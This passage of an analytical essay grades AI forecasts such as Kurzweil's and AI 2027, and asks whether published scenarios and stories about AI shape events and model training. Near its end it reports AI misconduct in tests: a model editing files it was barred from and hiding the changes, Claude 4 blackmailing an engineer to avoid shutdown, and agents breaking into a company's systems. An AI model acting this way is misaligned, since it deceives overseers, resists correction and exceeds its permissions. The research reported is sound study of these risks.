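independent ones. Fifteen predictions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

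### Early predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, and reduced each to a single year. Experts' predictions were commonly fifty years apart. The Maes-Garreau law is the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34% of the expert predictions lay 16 to 25 years ahead.

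They also concluded that experts added nothing, because predictions by non-experts, and 15 predictions that had already failed, followed much the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that the comparison with non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, and Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted people by field instead, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The comparison with failed predictions is also weak, because only predictions of fairly early dates could have failed by 2012.

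AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, leaving 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. People who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

Six public predictions from before 1980 fit AI's early reputation for overconfidence, since all were more optimistic than the typical later prediction. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that a larger survey from the 1970s was not especially optimistic. Most of the computer scientists who answered it did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

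Armstrong and Sotala thought people could predict "grind", meaning steady work and money, much better than insight. Moravec, for example, predicted a supercomputer as powerful as a brain for 2010. In 2003, Virginia Tech reached his estimate of the brain's computing power with 1,100 Apple desktop computers that cost about $5 million, but nobody yet knew how to make such a machine think.

### Kurzweil's predictions and dates for nanotechnology

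Kurzweil made so many dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that others could grade them in bulk. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong recruited nine volunteers to assess 172 predictions for 2009. Of their verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 as correct. In 2020, 34 volunteers assessed 105 of his predictions for 2019 and found about a quarter true or weakly true and about half plainly false.

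These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The assessors counted this as two predictions, so he got credit for saying that local roads would stay mostly the same. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score.

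A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts as 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That hit rate would be superb if everyone else had given the events a 10% chance, but poor if everyone had expected them.

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029, can't be checked yet. Many people thought it extreme when he made it, but Patel now expects AI to match the best experts by 2030. Someone who judged the 2029 prediction by how Kurzweil's predictions about roads and virtual reality turned out might have dismissed it too quickly.

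The early dates for molecular manufacturing have done worse. According to MIT Technology Review, Drexler expected it within a few decades, which is too vague to check against a particular date, though four decades have passed since *Engines of Creation*. Freitas and Merkle predicted a first assembler between 2015 and 2019, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology gave 2022 as the latest date for nanofactories. Both predictions were wrong. Much less effort has gone into nanofactories than into AI, which weakens these failures as a reason to discount AI dates.

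### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists for probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

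| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised by progress in AI, but across all 38 questions they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. In both AI and climate technology, experts in the field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times the true figure, while the superforecasters' was 32 times.

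Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, the result supports starting with the current trend and departing from it only for a reason.

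### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The 421 forecasters in a survey by AI Digest expected much faster progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
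| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but much less accurate on real-world effects. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error on revenue, because the survey gave $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue only to double or triple in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

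Other results from 2026 also suggest that people underestimated AI progress. Cotra graded her January forecasts in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By early March, her forecast for the time horizon of AI on software tasks already looked too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and AI company leaders slightly faster. Developments that company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

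Todd's comparison covers many forecasts but only one period, in which AI progress sped up. Similar forecasts collected before the funding collapse of the 1980s would probably have shown the opposite error.

### The Riemann hypothesis

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts answered above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

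Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven when the experts answered. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs line by line, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

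A forecast of 60% by 2040 makes an early success possible but unlikely. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year, or less than 10% by the end of 2026. Most of the experts presumably put more of the probability in the 2030s, which would make a proof in 2026 even more surprising. Such a proof counts most against the quarter of experts with the lowest forecasts. Someone who had equally trusted an expert who said 81% and one who said 30% should now favour the first by 2.7 to one.

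In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used this problem as their example of an insight whose arrival nobody can predict, and guessed that a proof was not close because the problem had been open for so long. The experts' wide disagreement in 2025 suggests that Armstrong and Sotala were right that such dates are hard to predict.

### *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the best test of a detailed story, because enough time has passed to check nearly all of it.

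| In the story | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots become popular | 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | By 2024 | Major controls began in October 2022 |
| AI hype peaks | 2023 | Investment was still growing in 2026 |
| AI matches human experts at Diplomacy | 2025 | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 |
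| Developers let models work longer before they answer | 2025 | OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 |
| Useful AI assistants arrive | 2026 | Programmers were using coding agents widely by 2025 |
| The internet splits into four territories | By 2026 | This has not happened |

Writing for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the story a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". He later worked with Kokotajlo, so he is not a neutral judge, but the table supports his assessment on the technology. Most of the technical events happened, several of them earlier than in the story. The clearest failure is the prediction about politics and culture.

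It is also only one success, and its author became well known partly because of it. If fifty people had written such histories in 2021, the best would look impressive even if all fifty had been guessing. Few people wrote one, which weakens this objection, but nobody has collected and graded the others.

### Measuring the pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project estimates how fast real events are moving through its scenario *AI 2027*. If something takes six months in the scenario and nine months in reality, its pace is 67%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%.

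That number depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally gave a pace of 75%, but the group preferred to average within each category first so that computing power would not dominate. The baseline also matters. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the mistaken graph the group had shared. AI's contribution to research speed looked far behind, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of that contribution at the start of the story.

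In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall estimate to about 75%. A month later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. They had dropped some of the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress on SWE-bench had been slow. Part of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from the change of metrics.

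The group converts the pace into a date by lengthening the rest of the scenario's timeline in proportion. At a pace of 75%, it expects the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo calculates that 60% would mean early 2028. Both dates fit a scenario that reaches the milestone about 20 months after publication, since 20 / 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 / 0.6 is about 33. The same calculation gives February 2027 for a pace of 90% and August 2027 for 70%.

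This assumes a constant pace, which the group did not quite believe in February. At a constant 65%, the takeoff would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

### What *AI 2027* got right and wrong

The group that wrote the scenario considers its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The group also correctly predicted that in 2025 personal assistants would struggle to attract users while coding agents began to change programmers' work. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Some of the correct predictions were easy, as the group admits, because several statements about how companies train AI were already true when it published the scenario in April 2025.

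The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", matched events much less well. In the story, the Chinese government merges its AI companies into one project and pours computing power into it. By August the group had seen no sign of this, though it thought the story was about right to put Chinese models roughly six months behind. The race among American companies is also closer than in the story. In February the group put the leader's advantage at zero to two months, instead of three to nine. It also thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached OpenBrain's level of security at that point in the story, which should be enough to keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

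The group's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI. The share of Americans who told pollsters that technology was the country's most important problem hardly rose. The authors reply that people clearly pay more attention to AI than they did a year earlier, and that the survey question may have been a poor measure. They may be right about the survey, but if forecasters can replace a measure after missing it, they will record few misses.

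In April 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch published a review, *AI 2027 Update*, which found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events. The review was only partly independent, because FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed to the original timelines work, though with later dates. In the scenario, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic's security researchers gave almost the same explanation for the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then restricted to about 40 organisations.

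Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the government's contractor sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms, and a judge blocked the order. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both. But the government and the leading company grow closer in the story, so a reader looking for differences could count this episode as a miss. FutureSearch concedes that it cannot measure how many details of a story came true. It also noticed that China had done little.

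In *Situational Awareness* (2024), another influential forecast, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that it would set off a contest between states. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) found a similar gap between technology and politics. It rated three of his main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall behind, which matters for his claim that the United States could keep a decisive lead.

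### How the forecasters' medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the scenario, kept changing their forecasts as events unfolded. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved later, to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, because METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than the five and a half they had assumed, and because the latest coding agents had impressed them. FutureSearch moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031.

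A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because someone who knows they will move their date earlier next year should move it now. Such reversals therefore don't show bad forecasting. But the dates moved by more than a year in each direction within about twelve months, which shows how strongly they respond to a few recent models. A reader who saw only the January figures would have formed a quite different impression from one who saw only April's.

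### Do the hits support the later parts of the story?

The most important claims in *AI 2027* are about an intelligence explosion and the loss of human control, which the story places in 2027 and later. Its authors may have earned some trust as forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Larsen ranked 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. Kokotajlo, though, had answered before OpenAI announced a model that greatly raised several of the scores.

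There is little evidence that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil differ by many years on when AGI will arrive, but much less on next year's benchmark scores. They disagree about what a high score will mean for real work.

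A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories predicted something else. Suppose one theory predicts that research will keep accelerating once AI writes all the code, while another predicts that the speed-up will stall at threefold for lack of computing power. Both predict automated coding and perhaps a doubling of research speed, so seeing those would not help us choose between the theories, but seeing a tenfold speed-up would.

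The most relevant evidence so far is about research speed. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Cotra inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that algorithms there were improving two to three times as fast as before, mainly because of AI. If she is right, at least one company has caught up with the scenario on the measure that had been furthest behind, which makes the feedback loop more credible than it was in August. But the scenario's multiplier later rises to 25 and then 250, and Erdil's argument about scarce computing power applies to those later stages.

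There is less evidence about loss of control. FutureSearch describes a test in which researchers confined Mythos Preview and told it to try to break out. It got onto the internet and emailed one of them. Since it was following instructions, this is evidence of ability and not of a wish to escape. In another test, it edited files it was not supposed to touch and then hid the changes without being told to. That is closer to the deception in *AI 2027*, but the AI in the story has lasting goals of its own and conceals them through months of research.

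The two endings also depend on whether a few executives and officials decide to stop when they find out. Benchmark scores don't help predict that decision, and the scenario has so far been least accurate about how governments and the public behave.

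## Do published futures change what happens?

A published scenario, unlike a prediction of an eclipse, can change whether the events it describes happen, because executives and officials can read about themselves and act on it. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted event more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton, who named the effect in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast makes the event less likely, as when drivers hear of a traffic jam and take another road.

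Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten points in a published forecast frighten people into precautions that cut the chance by six points. A forecaster who publishes 40% lowers the chance to 16%, and so is too pessimistic. Only a forecast of 25% is still right after publication, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a figure exists as long as people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. But a government deciding whether to take precautions needs to know the chance of disaster with and without them, so the 25% figure is not much use to it.

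The sociology of expectations studies how promises affect technology. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described a cycle in which researchers promise a result, funders put it on their agendas, and the promise becomes a requirement the researchers have to meet. A promise attracts money and people, which makes success more likely but, as Nordmann complained, leaves less for other work. If results come late, disappointed funders may withdraw money from sound projects too, as they did with AI in the late 1980s.

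Moore's law shows how a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what chipmakers and their suppliers would need to have ready, and when. A company that planned for slower progress risked losing customers to competitors that kept to the schedule, so companies invested as if the forecast were true. The schedule still slipped in the 2010s, when shrinking transistors became much harder, even though the whole industry wanted to meet it.

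### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Muehlhauser and Hibbard credit exploratory engineering with the creation of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US research programme that President Clinton announced in January 2000. They trace this work back to Feynman's 1959 lecture on building things at very small scales, but cite no evidence that the work led to the programme.

Historians describe a less direct connection. In *The Visioneers* (2012), McCray shows how Drexler and the Foresight Institute got people excited about nanotechnology well before the government had a programme. Drexler explained molecular manufacturing to Senator Al Gore's subcommittee in 1992, and Gore was vice president when Clinton announced the programme. Clinton's speech had some of the same appeal as Drexler's books. He talked about detecting tumours only a few cells in size and storing the Library of Congress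 in a device the size of a sugar cube.

The programme's leaders mainly funded chemistry, materials and electronics, and avoided association with Drexler's factories. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy gave them another reason to do this when he warned in Wired magazine that self-copying machines could destroy the living world. Early drafts of Congress's 2003 law on the programme called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without machines to position them.

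There were other reasons to spend the money. The scanning tunnelling microscope had let scientists see and move single atoms, chipmakers needed smaller components, and agencies wanted bigger budgets for the physical sciences. The anthropologist Chris Toumey found that few scientists cited Feynman's lecture before the 1990s, and that the microscope's inventors had not relied on it.

There is evidence that the vision helped sell the programme, but not that the government would have spent much less without it. The calculations in *Nanosystems* clearly did not determine where the money went. The publicity may have partly worked against molecular manufacturing itself. Drexler had written about runaway self-copying machines as a warning, and the fear of them gave scientists a reason to avoid his whole proposal.

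### Who read *AI 2027*, and what they did next

Within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project had counted almost a million visitors to its website, and Axios reports that Vice President Vance read the scenario. But showing that it changed a decision would require evidence that an official intended to do one thing, read the scenario, and then did something else.

No such evidence has appeared in Vance's case. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. That July the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. The scenario probably did not cause the plan either, since Vance had already argued against cautious regulation in a speech in Paris in February, two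 months before the scenario came out.

Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He called for much more openness from AI companies and for them to use less of their computing power for AI research. He suggested 10% as an example, while recent estimates put the share at about half for both OpenAI and Anthropic. His spoken testimony did not mention *AI 2027*.

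Senators held the hearing mainly because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony that about 10,000 agents took part in the test, some 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 helped with the break-in. Senators would probably have held the hearing even if nobody had written a scenario. Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster may have helped him get invited, but the invitation gave him only a chance to influence a decision.

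Governments have also used scenarios in planning, as Britain's health department did, but this doesn't show that they now spend money differently. Even at Shell, most decision centres did not act on the 1972 scenarios.

Similarity between proposals is also weak evidence that one influenced the other. According to a report from the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project published its own plan for a slowdown, *AI 2040*, the same month. But the employees could have reached their view from what they saw at work.

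### Can a story about a race feed the race?

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, thinks that trying to predict AI accurately can make good outcomes less likely. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she objects that *AI 2027* makes its future look inevitable and gives readers little idea of what they could do about it. She compares such forecasts to hype in venture capital, where investors put so much money into a fashionable technology that it wins the market. Her interviewer adds that in military affairs, officials who assume a rival wants to escalate will read each of its moves that way, and their response may then cause the escalation.

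Better evidence for this charge comes from the earlier history of AI. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent most of the preceding two decades warning about such AI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

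Whether a story feeds a race depends on which beliefs it changes. Suppose a government assigns a value of 3 to both sides slowing down, 2 to racing whatever its rival does, and 0 to slowing down alone. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow down too, so a story that lowers its estimate from 70% to 60% will make it race. But if the story also convinces its leaders that racing is worth only 1, because nobody could control the result, the threshold falls to one-third and they should still slow down. *AI 2027* could have both effects. In it, China steals a model and stays close behind, which could make leaders expect their rival to race, and Vance's answer to Douthat was about China. But the race ending kills everyone, which could make racing seem less worthwhile.

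Kokotajlo replied to Huang online. By her account, he said his group did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence the companies much. He thought recommendations would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default, and he preferred a broad public conversation to relying on a few powerful people. Huang thinks he underrates his influence and should have waited until the recommendations were ready. Waiting for *AI 2040* would have delayed the scenario by fifteen months.

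The idea of a race would have spread even if critics had said nothing. The AI Futures Project points out that, before *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Without the critics, the public would have heard mainly from the companies. Open discussion also lets people challenge the assumption behind the race. At the September hearing, Liu reports, Senator Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did, and Senator Ruben Gallego asked why a government that tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

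### AI trained on stories about AI

AI systems can also learn from published futures. Language models learn to predict text that includes many stories of AI turning on people. Developers then train the models further to behave as intended, a stage called post-training. Some researchers worry that a model asked to act as a powerful AI will do what powerful AIs usually do in these stories.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responded in 2025 to the worry that stories about misaligned AI could make models misaligned. It argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining text, and that one scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of a model's training data. It discussed an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheated on tasks. Claude then cheated more, but post-training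 aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The paper added that if stories did turn out to matter, developers could leave out the bad ones or add good ones.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. Each version answered thousands of questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. One question, drawn from a passage in *AI 2027*, was whether an AI would design its successor to be loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful option before post-training.

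| Training text | Questions resembling the added texts | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added texts made up about 1% of the training data, or some 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main stage. A scenario of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 100,000 times to match that. Even at that volume, the bad examples raised the rate by only six points on similar questions and not at all on others. This supports the group's claim about any single story. But removing most discussion of AI had a larger effect, so the writing on the subject may matter as a whole.

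After post-training, the model trained with extra bad examples surprisingly chose harmful options less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. But when they added bad examples only near the end of the original training, some of the harm lasted. Their models were far weaker than today's leading systems, and choosing between two written options is a limited test of behaviour.

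In Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that post-training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not prepared the model to act on its own. The researchers think it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction, though they inferred this source and did not trace the behaviour to particular stories. Their explanation has some support, since misbehaviour increased in one test when they gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

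This weakens the AI Futures Project's reply, because post-training can override the stories only in situations it prepares the model for. A reader had raised this objection in 2025 in a comment on the group's post.

Later experiments support both sides. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model of about 110 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on documents telling it to follow a charter when assigning trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples favoured profit over the charter, compliance fell to 13%. A small amount of later training outweighed a huge number of documents. But for rules that the examples didn't cover, the documents still raised compliance from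 19% to 53%.

The type of character may also matter. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained AI assistants on 6,000 stories about people, and the assistants picked up habits from the characters they resembled. For example, if the helpful characters talked about bees in certain situations, a helpful assistant did too. By the same logic, a story about an assistant that seems helpful but secretly plots could have more effect than one about an obvious villain like the Terminator. The AI Futures Project acknowledged a similar possibility in a footnote, saying that an AI might identify with the one in *AI 2027* if the scenario proved accurate enough.

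### Scoring a warning that people heed

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks false. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, so some of the work may have been unnecessary. But those countries benefited from software that others had repaired.

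Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem. A forecaster might put the chance of a disaster at 40% without safeguards and 10% with them. If the government adopts the safeguards and nothing goes wrong, only the 10% forecast can be scored. That is fairer to the forecaster, but nobody learns whether the 40% was more accurate than a critic's 2%. Forecasts conditional on a slowdown also need care, because governments may slow AI development mainly when AI already looks dangerous. The risk could then be higher in futures with a slowdown, even if the slowdown itself reduces the risk.

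The AI Futures Project's timelines assume that nobody slows development down. If any delay could void such a forecast, it could never be proved wrong, so someone has to estimate how much each delay matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one such delay on 30 November 2026. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The main reasons were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

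The delay hardly changes the forecasts. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he considers this a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. The delay therefore would not explain why the full automation of AI research came a year later than predicted, if that happened.

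Other measures would matter more, such as Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that a rule like this, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If such a rule were adopted, a forecaster could fairly ask for that much extra time for a prediction to come true.

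These adjustments come from the group's own model, which could be wrong about both the original date and the effect of a delay. Publishing them before the outcome is known at least prevents the group from choosing a convenient figure afterwards. At the Senate hearing, Kokotajlo suggested a check that doesn't depend on the model. If companies really slow down, their measured progress towards automating research should slow too. Progress could also slow because good ideas or computing power run short, so the best comparison would be with a similar company that had not deliberately slowed down.
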